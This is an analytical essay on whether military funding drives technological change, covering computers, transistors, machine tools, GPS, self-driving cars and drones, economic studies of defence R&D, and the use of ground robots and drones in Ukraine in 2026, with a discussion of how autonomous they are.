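Nobody can yet check whether a singularity is coming, but history can partly test the claim that war comes first. Singer thinks armed forces pay for a technology and prove that it works, and that civilians then copy them. Five cases make a reasonable test: the electronic computer and its transistors, automatic machine tools, GPS, self-driving cars and small drones. The people who paid for each technology, the people who first used it and the people who spread it were often different.

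### The computer and the transistor

The Second World War ended before the US Army's computer, ENIAC, was ready. Its first program simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb, according to Ruttan. ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, left to start a computer company, and their first UNIVAC went to a civilian customer, the US Census Bureau, in 1951. Former Navy codebreaking staff founded a second company, in St. Paul. The office-machine maker Remington Rand bought both companies but then showed little enthusiasm for selling computers to businesses.

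IBM did far more to put computers into offices, and it entered the market because of the Korean War. It called its 1953 machine the Defense Calculator before renaming it the 701. IBM then worked on SAGE, an Air Force network for detecting hostile aircraft and choosing interceptors to meet them. Ruttan thinks SAGE was critical to IBM's decision to build a commercial computer entirely from transistors. IBM sold the System/360 to military and commercial customers from 1965, and it became the industry standard.

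The transistor began with civilian money. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, wanted something better than the vacuum tubes in its switching equipment, and its physicists built the first working transistor in December 1947. Hearing aids were among the first products to use transistors. But by 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development, and it soon helped five manufacturers build factories. Ruttan estimates that military and related buyers still accounted for almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales in 1960.

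Military buyers also wanted a second supplier for each part, so companies had to share knowledge they might otherwise have kept to themselves. These purchasing rules sped up the spread of the technology, although military secrecy often has the opposite effect.

### Machine tools that follow a tape

A numerically controlled machine tool cuts metal by following coded instructions, without anyone guiding the cutter by hand. The best-known history is David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984). John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, wanted a machine that could cut curved surfaces from calculated points. The US Air Force gave him a contract in 1949, and he brought in engineers from MIT, who demonstrated a milling machine controlled by punched tape in 1952. Few companies wanted one. The Air Force then paid for more than 100 machines and put them in its contractors' factories.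 It therefore both funded the research and created the first market.

Noble argued that because the Air Force needed very complicated aircraft parts and could afford almost any price, it backed a machine that was wrong for most workshops. In record-playback, a simpler rival method, the machine recorded the movements as a machinist made one part by hand, then repeated them. Noble thought managers rejected it partly because it left skilled machinists in control.

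Record-playback could only repeat what a machinist had already done, so it could not do the Air Force's hardest jobs, but it might have suited ordinary workshops. Unimate, an industrial robot that General Motors installed in 1961, used a similar method. An operator moved the arm through its task, and the machine stored the positions. Many small workshops did not get numerical control until the 1970s and 1980s, when Japanese firms built cheaper versions around microprocessors.

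In *Does public R&D funding crowd-in private R&D investment?*, Pallante, Russo and Roventini (2020) count the Air Force programme among the cases where military money did harm by drawing research away from more promising designs.

### GPS, self-driving cars and small drones

GPS has the clearest military origin of the five. In the 1960s, the US Navy began using an earlier satellite system, Transit, to help its missile submarines find their positions. The Pentagon began GPS in 1973 and had a full set of 24 satellites by the mid-1990s. A private company would have struggled to pay for the satellites, since anyone with a receiver can use the basic signal for free.

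Surveyors were already buying GPS receivers in the 1980s, before the armed forces had finished the system. In the Gulf War of 1991, US forces ran short of military receivers and bought thousands of commercial ones. Until May 2000, the Pentagon deliberately degraded the civilian signal, which could put a position off by about 100 metres. Most of the growth in GPS use in cars and phones came after that.

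The Pentagon put much less money into self-driving cars, but many of the industry's founders came out of races it sponsored. In March 2004 its research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, partly to help meet Congress's 2015 target for driverless combat vehicles. The best entry covered just over seven miles of a course of about 140 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won. A team from Carnegie Mellon University won a third race in 2007, on mock city streets with other traffic.

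Thrun went to Google, where in 2009 he started the project that became Waymo. Chris Urmson, the technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team, joined him and later co-founded the driverless-truck company Aurora. Jesse Levinson, a co-founder of the robotaxi firm Zoox, had worked on Stanford's 2007 car. Kyle Vogt, who co-founded Cruise, had worked as a student on an entry for the 2004 race. DARPA paid $5.5 million in prizes, plus grants to some teams, while Google spent about $1.1 billion on its project between 2009 and 2015. The Army missed the 2015 target, and the first people to use driverless cars regularly were civilian passengers.

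Civilian research on self-driving cars had already made progress without DARPA. In 1995 Ernst Dickmanns and his team drove a Mercedes from Munich to Denmark and back, mostly under computer control. Much of their work was part of Prometheus, a European programme that carmakers had started. But Dickmanns taught at a university run by the German armed forces, so this example isn't purely civilian.

Small drones mostly moved from civilian to military use. The US Army's hand-launched Ravens cost roughly $35,000 each. Meanwhile, phone makers were buying so many cameras, motion sensors, GPS chips and batteries that hobbyists could afford them too. DJI, founded in Shenzhen in 2006, used similar parts in the Phantom, a ready-to-fly quadcopter it began selling in 2013 for under $700. By 2016 Islamic State was dropping grenades from consumer drones in Iraq, and both sides in Ukraine later used them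 in very large numbers. Military money had still helped consumer drones indirectly by funding GPS, which they relied on.

| Technology | Who paid for the early work | Who used it first | Who spread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic computer | US Army | Weapons scientists | Offices, then households |
| Transistor | AT&T, then also the US Army | Telephone and hearing-aid companies | Military buyers, then consumer electronics firms |
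| Numerically controlled machine tools | US Air Force | Aircraft contractors | Civilian workshops |
| GPS | US Department of Defense | US forces and surveyors | Drivers and phone owners |
| Self-driving cars | DARPA, carmakers and universities, then Google | Civilian passengers | Robotaxi firms |
| Small drones | US Army for the Raven, phone makers and hobbyists for the quadcopter | US Army for the Raven, hobbyists for the quadcopter | Consumers, then armies |

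The military funded every technology in the table early on, but its money did not start the transistor and was only one source of funding for self-driving cars and small drones. As the last column shows, civilians brought most of these technologies into wide use, though the armed forces were the main buyers of transistors for a time.

### Ruttan's case for war

In an earlier book, Ruttan credited American technology to government in general. He later wrote that the military's role had been "sitting there in plain sight", so in his 2006 book he asked whether civilians would have developed each general-purpose technology anyway. He reluctantly concluded that each of the industries would have come substantially later without military support. He thought the internet might have taken at least another decade, and that nobody would have developed nuclear power at all.

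Ruttan thinks most general-purpose technologies need several decades of support before they are commercially viable, while private investors rarely look even ten years ahead. The benefits also spread so widely that the company doing the research captures only a small part of them. A defence ministry can fund the research despite both problems if it wants the product badly enough.

Long-term public funding evidently doesn't have to come from a defence budget. Ruttan himself supplies a good counterexample in modern biotechnology. For more than three decades from the late 1930s, private foundations, science and health agencies, and national energy laboratories paid for almost all the genetics behind it. When American and Soviet defence agencies began to explore biological weapons, they had to turn to university and health laboratories for expertise.

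The answer also depends on how far back one traces the research. In the 1960s, a Pentagon study called HINDSIGHT traced the research behind twenty weapons systems over about twenty years and found that military need had motivated most of it. Two studies for the National Science Foundation covered a longer period and gave more weight to earlier science unrelated to weapons. Both findings can be right. The atomic bomb project, for example, was military, but it began with a discovery by two chemists in Berlin in 1938.

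### Later, or by another route

Jurgen Brauer, an economist who studies war and peace, objects in his *Review article* that Ruttan never shows what would have happened without the military. Researchers don't stop work when the military doesn't fund them. Physicists would still have wanted to share data between computers, and the National Science Foundation, which took over part of the network in the 1980s, could have funded it from the start. Some support for this comes from Britain, where Donald Davies, at the civilian National Physical Laboratory, independently worked out packet switching, the method the internet still uses to split messages into small pieces.

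Brauer cites two working computers from 1941 as examples of civilian origins, one built by John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry in Iowa and the other by Konrad Zuse in Germany. Neither is ideal, because the Iowa machine could not run different programs, and Zuse's used relays instead of electronics and had some money from an aviation research institute. A better example is LEO, which J. Lyons, a British company known for its tea shops, built for office work and began using in 1951. But Lyons based LEO on a Cambridge University computer, whose underlying ideas came from the Army-funded team that had built ENIAC.

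Brauer's suggestion that airships might have served passengers better than aeroplanes is harder to accept. Airlines had their own reasons to prefer aeroplanes, which were faster and coped better with bad weather.

Europe's Galileo, a civilian-controlled alternative to GPS, began service in 2016, more than twenty years after the Pentagon completed GPS. European governments paid for it largely because they didn't want to depend on the American military. This suggests that without military money, satellite navigation would have arrived decades later. Computers might have been delayed by only a few years, since several civilian groups were already working on them.

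If a technology would have arrived later without military money, that money deserves credit only for the years it saved. Crooked Timber's *War and Technological Progress* argues that people who credit war with new technologies ignore opportunity cost, the value of what the same money and scientists could otherwise have produced. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology is worth $100 billion a year to civilians and military money brings it forward by ten years. The military contribution is then $1 trillion, even if civilians use the technology for a century. If the same engineers would otherwise have brought forward another technology, worth $60 billion a year, by ten years, the net gain falls to $400 billion. If the other technology would have been worth more than $100 billion a year, the military project left civilians poorer than they would otherwise have been.

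Military buyers can also lock a technology into a design that suits them. The US Navy chose a water-cooled reactor for its first nuclear submarine in 1950. The Atomic Energy Commission used that work for an early power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and by the mid-1960s American utilities had settled on water-cooled designs. Pallante and colleagues list this as another case where military money diverted research from better options. Ruttan may be right that American nuclear power needed the military, but civilians may still have got a worse reactor than they could have had later.

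### The projects nobody remembers

Lists of military inventions almost always include the internet and GPS but seldom the nuclear-powered bomber, on which the US spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 without ever flying one. According to Brauer, Ruttan conceded that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield nicknamed Star Wars, had yet to produce a general-purpose technology.

People study the successful projects and forget the rest, which creates selection bias. Suppose a defence ministry funds 1,000 projects, a civilian agency funds 250, and 2 percent of each become famous. The ministry then has 20 successes and the agency has five. A historian who studied only those 25 would find that 80 percent were military, even though projects from both were equally likely to succeed.

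The American figures are similarly lopsided. Ruttan writes that military and related research received at least two-thirds of federal research money in almost every year after the Second World War. We should therefore expect military money to have paid for most of the famous federally funded technologies, even if it worked no better than other federal money.

The result also depends on when you count. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a programme to build intelligent machines, including a driverless scout vehicle. It missed most of its goals, and in 1993 it looked like a dead end. But Carnegie Mellon had built some of its early driverless vans with that money, and in 2007 the university won DARPA's urban race for driverless cars. Ruttan similarly admitted that if he had been writing in the mid-1970s, he would have seen little commercial promise in the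 AI research that DARPA had funded since the early 1960s.

### Does defence research draw in private research?

Economists can reduce selection bias by counting all the spending, including money that produced nothing. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) asked whether government research money leads companies to spend more or less of their own money on research. A grant might increase company spending by paying for a laboratory that also serves commercial projects, or reduce it by drawing scarce engineers away from those projects.

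Moretti and colleagues used 23 years of data on 26 industries in richer countries, and a second set covering French companies from 1980 to 2015. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore predicted each industry's defence research money from the change in its country's total defence research spending and the industry's fixed share of that total. Aerospace always gets a large share and textiles a very small one. When a terrorist attack or a new president raises the total, aerospace gets extra money for reasons unrelated to its commercial prospects.

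A 10 percent rise in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent rise in privately funded research in the same industry or company. In American aerospace, $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 led to an estimated $1.9 billion of additional private research. After the September 11 attacks, private research rose quickly in aerospace and information technology compared with industries less tied to the military, according to a summary on the economics site VoxEU. The two groups had followed similar paths before the attacks.

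Pallante and colleagues found a smaller percentage effect in American states between 1968 and 2017. A 10 percent increase in defence research spending raised private research spending by 1.1 to 1.4 percent over four to five years. The two results are closer than they look, because private research spending in a state can be much larger than defence research spending. In a hypothetical state with $1 billion of defence research and $5 billion of private research, a 10 percent increase in defence research is $100 million, and a 1.2 percent increase in private research is $60 million.

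So there is little evidence here that defence contracts simply displace private research. But the estimated productivity gains were small. American spending on defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this raised yearly productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points. Over ten years, that would make the economy about 0.05 percent more productive. They also warn that they did not compare defence research with other kinds of public research.

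### Defence against other public research

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) made that comparison in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They found 257 large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies between 1947 and 2019. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress had made each change, and excluded 46 that were responses to the state of the economy. Then they tracked American productivity for 15 years after each of the remaining changes.

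Fieldhouse and Mertens found that an increase in non-defence research large enough to raise the government's accumulated stock of research by 1 percent raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent, with most of the gain appearing after eight to 15 years. They estimate that non-defence research has a yearly return of 140 to 210 percent. After increases in defence research, productivity rose somewhat between the second and eighth years, but they found no lasting gain within 15 years.

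They suggest secrecy and the type of work as possible reasons. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, such as improving a particular product, while increases in non-defence spending put more into basic research, which other people can use more widely. They also allow that defence research may take longer to produce benefits. The internet took about 25 years to go from a military experiment to a mass market, so a 15-year window would miss most of the benefits.

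Timing may explain much of the apparent contradiction between the two studies. Moretti and colleagues relate private research to government research a year earlier. Fieldhouse and Mertens also find an early rise, with the stock of private research up by as much as 85 cents per defence dollar after about five years, but the stock later ends up as much as 88 cents lower. Companies may bring forward research they would have done anyway, or cut back when the contracts end.

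Part of the disagreement with Ruttan is over what counts as military. Ruttan counts NASA, the space agency, as defence-related. Fieldhouse and Mertens class it as non-defence, and it received most of the extra non-defence money in their data. The same Apollo contract can therefore support either Ruttan's thesis or the case for civilian research. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave NASA out, the productivity gain is about the same size but much less certain, so their result does not depend entirely on this choice.

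Military funding may work differently in wartime. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of American war research from 1941. The office and its predecessor signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in today's money, and at the peak of the war the government was funding the work behind nearly one in eight American patents. The paper compares counties and technologies that received a lot of this money with others that had followed the same trend before the war. By 1970, the most heavily funded were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than those without funding.

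The growth came mainly from new companies and firms that moved in, rather than from the original contractors, so a few years of war money seem to have started self-sustaining clusters. Some of that growth could have been drawn from other American counties. But American patenting in the funded technologies also pulled ahead of foreign patenting, which firms moving within the country would not explain.

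This is the best statistical evidence for Ruttan, though it is narrower than his thesis. Before the war the federal government funded very little research outside agriculture, so the evidence compares wartime funding with almost no public funding. Civilian scientists also ran the office, and its work included penicillin and malaria treatments. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat caution against generalising too far from the wartime case.

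### Following the patents

A patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so researchers can use citations to follow ideas between military and civilian work. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid, 2017) examined 17,735 inventions that 35 defence-related organisations patented between 2006 and 2010, of which 2,112 were military. Comparing patents from the same organisations removes many of the differences between military and civilian manufacturers. Schmid found no significant difference in how often later patents cited the military and non-military inventions.

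Schmid's central estimate is that military patents got about 3 percent fewer citations than civilian ones, though the data are consistent with anything from roughly 11 percent fewer to 6 percent more. A large gap is therefore unlikely among published patents. But the data leave out secret inventions, and Schmid counted citations from all later patents, including military ones, so a new missile patent that cites an old one counts as diffusion. His finding therefore doesn't show that civilians use military ideas as readily as civilian ones.

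*Dual use inventions* (Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues, 2022) looked for civilian patents that cited military ones. Civilian reuse of military patents filed between 2002 and 2012 became less common over that period. Civilian inventors also took longer than other military inventors to reuse these patents, and weapons and ammunition were among the technologies they reused least.

Large defence companies draw overwhelmingly on civilian knowledge. Acosta, Coronado and colleagues (2020), in *Civil-Military Patents and Technological Knowledge Flows into the Leading Defense Firms*, found that 96 percent of the patents cited by 71 such companies were civilian. This is less surprising given that the companies include General Electric and Hewlett Packard, and that 94 percent of the group's own patents were civilian too.

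The most ambitious attempt to measure how technology moves from military to civilian use (spin-off) and the other way (spin-on) is *Guns and butter* (2025), an article from MIT's Security Studies Program. It covers 116,097 defence-related patents published between 2012 and 2022, and measures spin-off by the civilian patents that cite them and spin-on by the civilian patents they cite. It counts only citations between organisations in the same country, to show how well each country connects its military and civilian sectors. The measure is noisy, as the article acknowledges, and it excludes patents no longer in force, including many that their owners had let lapse.

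On this measure, China produces a large but inefficient flow of knowledge between the military and civilian sectors. The article expects the US to keep a lasting advantage, especially in how well its defence companies draw on advanced civilian technology. Ruttan also expected the armed forces to end up borrowing from civilians, because he thought a technology that begins with military money depends on it less as it matures.

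## What robots have changed at the front in Ukraine

The best current evidence on whether soldiers' work has changed comes from Ukraine, since patents and research budgets can only show where a military technology came from. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both sides have begun building drones by the million, and by late 2026 almost every Ukrainian brigade had a unit for ground robots.

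### Ground robot missions in 2026

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence publishes a monthly count of the missions that ground robots complete, which are mostly supply and evacuation. The figures below come from *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) for the months up to July, UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) for August, and the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) for October.

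| Month of 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,664 |
| July | 19,969 |
| August | 25,143 |
| October | 31,398 |

The count more than quadrupled in nine months, doubling about every four and a half months. Growth was fastest between April and August, then slowed from August to October to a rate that would double the count about every six months. In October 2025 the robots had completed fewer than 3,000 missions, according to KATC's *Ukraine's ground robots now running 9,000 missions a month* (2026).

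At first, most of the growth in missions came from new users. Lesia Bidochko, a political scientist in Kyiv, reports that 117 military units had ground robots in January and 230 had them in May (*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, 2026). That works out at 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the average unit was using its robots no more than before. The number of units with robots nearly doubled within months, which is diffusion, the third sense of "first".

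### Supply runs and evacuation

Trucks can still carry supplies to distribution points well behind the front. Soldiers used to move them from there in pickups, then on smaller vehicles, and finally on their backs. Drones now watch those routes and attack almost anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front, an area known as the "kill zone". Ground robots have taken over much of the last stretch.

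In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of ground robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and only 2 percent are combat. Its robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and were delivering 300 tons a month a year later. Bidochko reports that robots make up to 90 percent of deliveries in another unit, the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment. A colonel quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* puts his brigade's share at 70 percent. These units are among the most heavily equipped in the army, so the average share across the army is probably lower.

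The robots also bring back the wounded. In autumn 2025, one badly wounded soldier lay trapped for 33 days. Mines, drones and gunfire destroyed the first six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him out alive after a journey of 64 kilometres. TechRadar's *'UGVs are the new future of warfare'* gives an average price of about $30,000 per robot. At that price, the six lost robots cost about $180,000, a small loss compared with the lives of a rescue team.

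It is hard to tell how common such rescues are. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations, while UA.News puts their share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3 percent. UA.News may be including every ambulance trip between a field station and a hospital in its total, which would explain much of the gap, but that is a guess. Few other brigades may use robots as much as the 3rd does.

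### Artillery, tanks and reconnaissance

Artillery caused about 80 percent of casualties at the start of the full-scale war, according to Euromaidan Press (2026), a Ukrainian news site. Drones have since overtaken it. Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or put permanently out of action in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of those losses, or 71 percent, to drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

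Many of these are first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. Frank Sauer, who studies military technology at a German armed forces university, said in Kurier's *Warum Drohnen für einen Sieg der Ukraine nicht reichen* that a single soldier with such a drone can attack targets that once took an artillery battalion to hit.

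Drones seem to have replaced other ways of killing more than they have added to them. Euromaidan Press puts total Russian losses at 430,000 in 2024 and 418,000 in 2025, a slight fall even though drone use was growing quickly. Losses fell partly because Russia responded to drones by sending soldiers forward in small groups instead of in massed assaults.

Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults because a tank close to the front is easy to see and much cheaper drones can destroy it. Scouting has also shifted to drones. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch that specialises in drones and robots, flew 710,564 missions between September and November 2026, and nearly 275,000 of them were for reconnaissance, according to UNIAN (2026). An officer in one of its brigades said infantry often act as observers and leave the killing to drones.

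### Holding ground, repairs and command

In late 2025 a single robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days without any soldiers there. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* adds that the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry and that the Russians there had surrendered.

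These cases are impressive but still unusual. In November, Ukraine reportedly sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines near Lyman, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Ukraine's most successful use of robots in an attack also involved many soldiers. During Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive around Lyman that Ukraine revealed in September, robots supported the infantry by scouting, clearing obstacles, bringing supplies and firing on Russian positions. Mick Ryan, who has written about military robots since 2018, says this added robots to the usual mix of infantry, armour and artillery without replacing it (Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*).

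Commanders expect robots to do more, but their figures are estimates, not measured results. Andriy Biletskyi, the head of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, has said that units making full use of ground robots could need up to 30 percent fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 percent fewer. A 2024 General Staff model is the source of an often-repeated estimate that robots could cut casualties in the units they support by up to 30 percent.

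Robots have added to maintenance work. A platoon commander in the 59th Assault Brigade told Business Insider that his unit had received 40 to 50 different models and only one was ready to use on delivery, according to UNIAN's *Не нові дрони, а сервіс* (2026). About 270 Ukrainian companies make some 550 models, with different motors, connectors and even nuts and bolts, as an officer complains in BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026). The commanders who spoke to Business Insider wanted standard spare parts, training and repair services more than new robots.

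Command has changed less. People still choose the missions and, in nearly all cases, the targets. But officers in the 3rd Army Corps say the shared real-time picture from the robots has cut paperwork and let junior officers decide more for themselves. AI also helps plan some operations, according to a Reuters report (Hunder, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*).

### Did the robots save labour or move it?

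Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally needs another operator. Ground robots need one for hours at a time. The Lowy Institute describes a robot that made 18 supply trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, almost five hours a trip. If every mission in October took that long, operators had to supervise about 154,000 hours of driving. At 200 hours a month each, that is full-time work for about 770 people, not counting mechanics, trainers or the drone crews who watch the route. There seems to be no public total for any of these jobs.

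Whether this saves labour depends on how the supplies would otherwise travel. An infantryman can carry about 20 kilograms over a distance, while a supply robot carries 200 to 600. The table applies these figures to the 3rd Assault Brigade's 300 tons a month, assuming that each trip takes 4.9 hours and occupies one person.

| How the 300 tons travel | Trips | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| On soldiers' backs | 15,000 | 74,000 |
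| By robot, 200 kg at a time | 1,500 | 7,400 |
| By robot, 600 kg at a time | 500 | 2,500 |

Even if each robot trip occupied three people instead of one, the robots would save at least two-thirds of the hours. But earlier in the war, a pickup truck with one driver normally made the same trip, much faster than a robot and with less labour. Ground robots save a great deal of work, but that work exists only because drones stopped trucks from using the roads.

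Robots have more clearly changed where people work. A robot's operator can sit up to 50 kilometres away and hand over to a colleague at the end of a shift. Some artillery work has also moved from gun crews to thousands of small drone crews. The Unmanned Systems Forces reported that 82 of their soldiers were killed between September and November, about one for every 8,700 missions. That rate is low, but drone crews are also targets. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) describes a drone pilot whose knee was shattered when a Russian drone followed him into a building. A ground robot later helped evacuate him.

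Ukraine also has too few soldiers, so some robots do jobs it has nobody to do. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the front line as increasingly held by machines. These robots change how the army fights without replacing particular soldiers.

### How much of this is autonomous?

Most of these machines are remotely controlled. The main study of their autonomy is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar wrote in March 2025 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

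AI helped most in the last stage of flight, when pilots often lost contact with the drone. Software could take over and guide it to its target. CSIS found that this raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so crews needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

The two sets of figures are consistent, since a crew with a hit rate of 10 to 20 percent needs five to ten drones per hit on average. But they come from the people who make and use the drones, not from a controlled trial, and a drone only had to land within a "reasonable radius" of its target to count as a hit. Few drones had the software at first. In 2024, Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine's engineers had retrained publicly available AI models on footage from the front, so this software also began partly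 as civilian technology.

No system in regular use found, chose and attacked targets by itself. AI handled separate functions such as navigating and recognising and following targets, but people made the decision to attack. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but operators still steered the robots.

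There is now evidence that some drones choose their own targets. According to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, in October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a Russian V2U, a strike drone that identifies and selects targets on its own. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone on its way and that it then chose its final target itself. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, goes further, but people still decided to launch the drone and where to send it.

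Ground robots have lagged behind drones in autonomy because they have to cross craters, mud and ruins. In November 2026 a Ukrainian unit reported that a robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without an operator steering it. Soldiers had chosen and scanned the route beforehand, so the robot's autonomy was limited to driving.

Such cases remain rare. The head of Ark Robotics, a robot maker, estimates that no more than 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. In September, Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology specialist, judged that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones had not arrived, though she thought hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years (McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*). The CSIS finding therefore still describes most of the war, with a few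 drones as exceptions. The large-scale change in soldiers' work came from remotely controlled robots, with AI helping at particular moments.

### How far to trust the figures

Nearly all these numbers come from Ukraine, which has good reason to present its robots as a success. Units also earn points for the missions and hits they record. They can spend the points on equipment in an online market named after Brave1, the state agency that checks videos of the hits. The videos make it hard to invent a hit, but they may not prevent two units from claiming the same one.

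Official counts of destroyed Russian ground robots can differ widely. The defence ministry says Ukrainian drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 between January and late November 2026 (LB.ua, *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року*, 2026), but the General Staff's total for the whole war since 2022 is only 3,213 (Vivdych, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, 2026). The ministry's count includes robots that were only disabled, some of which Russia may have repaired, but nobody has publicly reconciled the two numbers.

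The share of casualties attributed to drones has a similar problem. The Spectator's *The drone delusion* (2026) gives an estimate for March of 33,600 drone casualties out of 35,000, or 96 percent. If both this estimate and the September figures are right, Russian losses from everything except drones rose from 1,400 to about 13,500 a month. Operation Vivaldi may explain some of the increase, but a nearly tenfold rise looks more like a difference in counting. Another article from the Kyiv Independent (2026) puts the share at around 80 percent for both sides together. All of these estimates make drones the leading cause of casualties, so that conclusion is much safer than the 71 percent figure.

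Mission counts are probably a more reliable measure of activity, and the monthly figures add up to the totals the ministry announced separately. But they are a poor measure of success, because units log the missions they complete and leave out robots that got stuck or blew up on the way. TechRadar reports that units lose 10 to 15 percent of the robots they deploy, though they later repair many of these. One brigade was losing two to five a day in late 2025. A mission that delivers a few batteries also counts the same as one that saves a life. Tons delivered and casualties recovered would be better measures, but only a few brigades publish them.

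### Russia and the fighting with Iran

Russia makes more than six million drones a year, according to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*, and its drones are the main reason Ukraine needs ground robots. In January 2026, Russia stepped up a drone campaign against Ukrainian supply lines far behind the front (ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*). Its AI-guided drones work on much the same principles as Ukraine's, and one Ukrainian expert says Russia is only one or two steps behind in some areas.

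Russia uses fewer ground robots than Ukraine. Researchers have documented at least 32 Russian models and confirmed that at least 20 have been used in combat, but Bidochko finds far fewer Russian missions than Ukrainian ones. Both armies face drones along the same front, so danger alone can't explain the difference. Russia has more soldiers and may be under less pressure to spare them. Ukraine's defence ministry says the loss of robots forces Russia to send troops and scarce armoured vehicles on supply runs instead. If so, Russian units had already come to depend on the robots.

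In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Iran used long-range Shahed-136 drones, which cost about $35,000 each, against American bases, radar stations and supply hubs across the Middle East. One strike on a base in Kuwait in April killed six American service members. Most of the drones were shot down, but the interceptors cost between $4 million and $12 million each, so even the cheapest cost as much as about 114 drones. The Week reports that repeated attacks badly depleted American stocks of interceptors.

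Cheap drones changed the cost of defending a base more than they changed anyone's job. An air-defence crew does much the same work against a Shahed as against a missile, though it may run out of ammunition sooner. The Iranian case is good evidence that cheap drones can hurt a much richer opponent, but only weak evidence that robots are replacing soldiers.

### Analysts who think drones matter less

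Some analysts think drones owe much of their success in Ukraine to the conditions there. Justin Bronk, of the British defence institute RUSI, argues that drones are so effective there partly because minefields and artillery also keep troops from moving, according to Centrum.cz's *Drony změnily taktiku na Ukrajině. Proč tanky a dělostřelectvo zůstávají důležité*. *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (Salinas and LeVay, 2026) compares drones to medieval cavalry, which some historians think dominated battlefields only because the infantry was bad. Drones might likewise look less impressive against an army that could move quickly and control the air.

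Others accept that drones have changed tactics but deny that they decide wars. Sauer says nobody can take and hold ground with drones. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Drone Revolution That Isn't* points out that Germany had formidable tanks and still lost the Second World War.

This second objection barely weakens the claim that robots have changed soldiers' work. A technology can, like the machine gun, change what hundreds of thousands of people do without winning the war for either side. The objection is also too sweeping, because Ukrainian sea drones have sunk or damaged at least 19 warships and largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

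Bronk's objection is stronger, because it limits how far the Ukrainian evidence applies elsewhere. Robots do best on repeated trips along known routes, which are common on a front that hardly moves. An army fighting far from home would have to bring its spare parts, repair teams and communications. Operation Vivaldi suggests that robots can also help an army on the move, but it is a single campaign, fought close to Ukraine's workshops.

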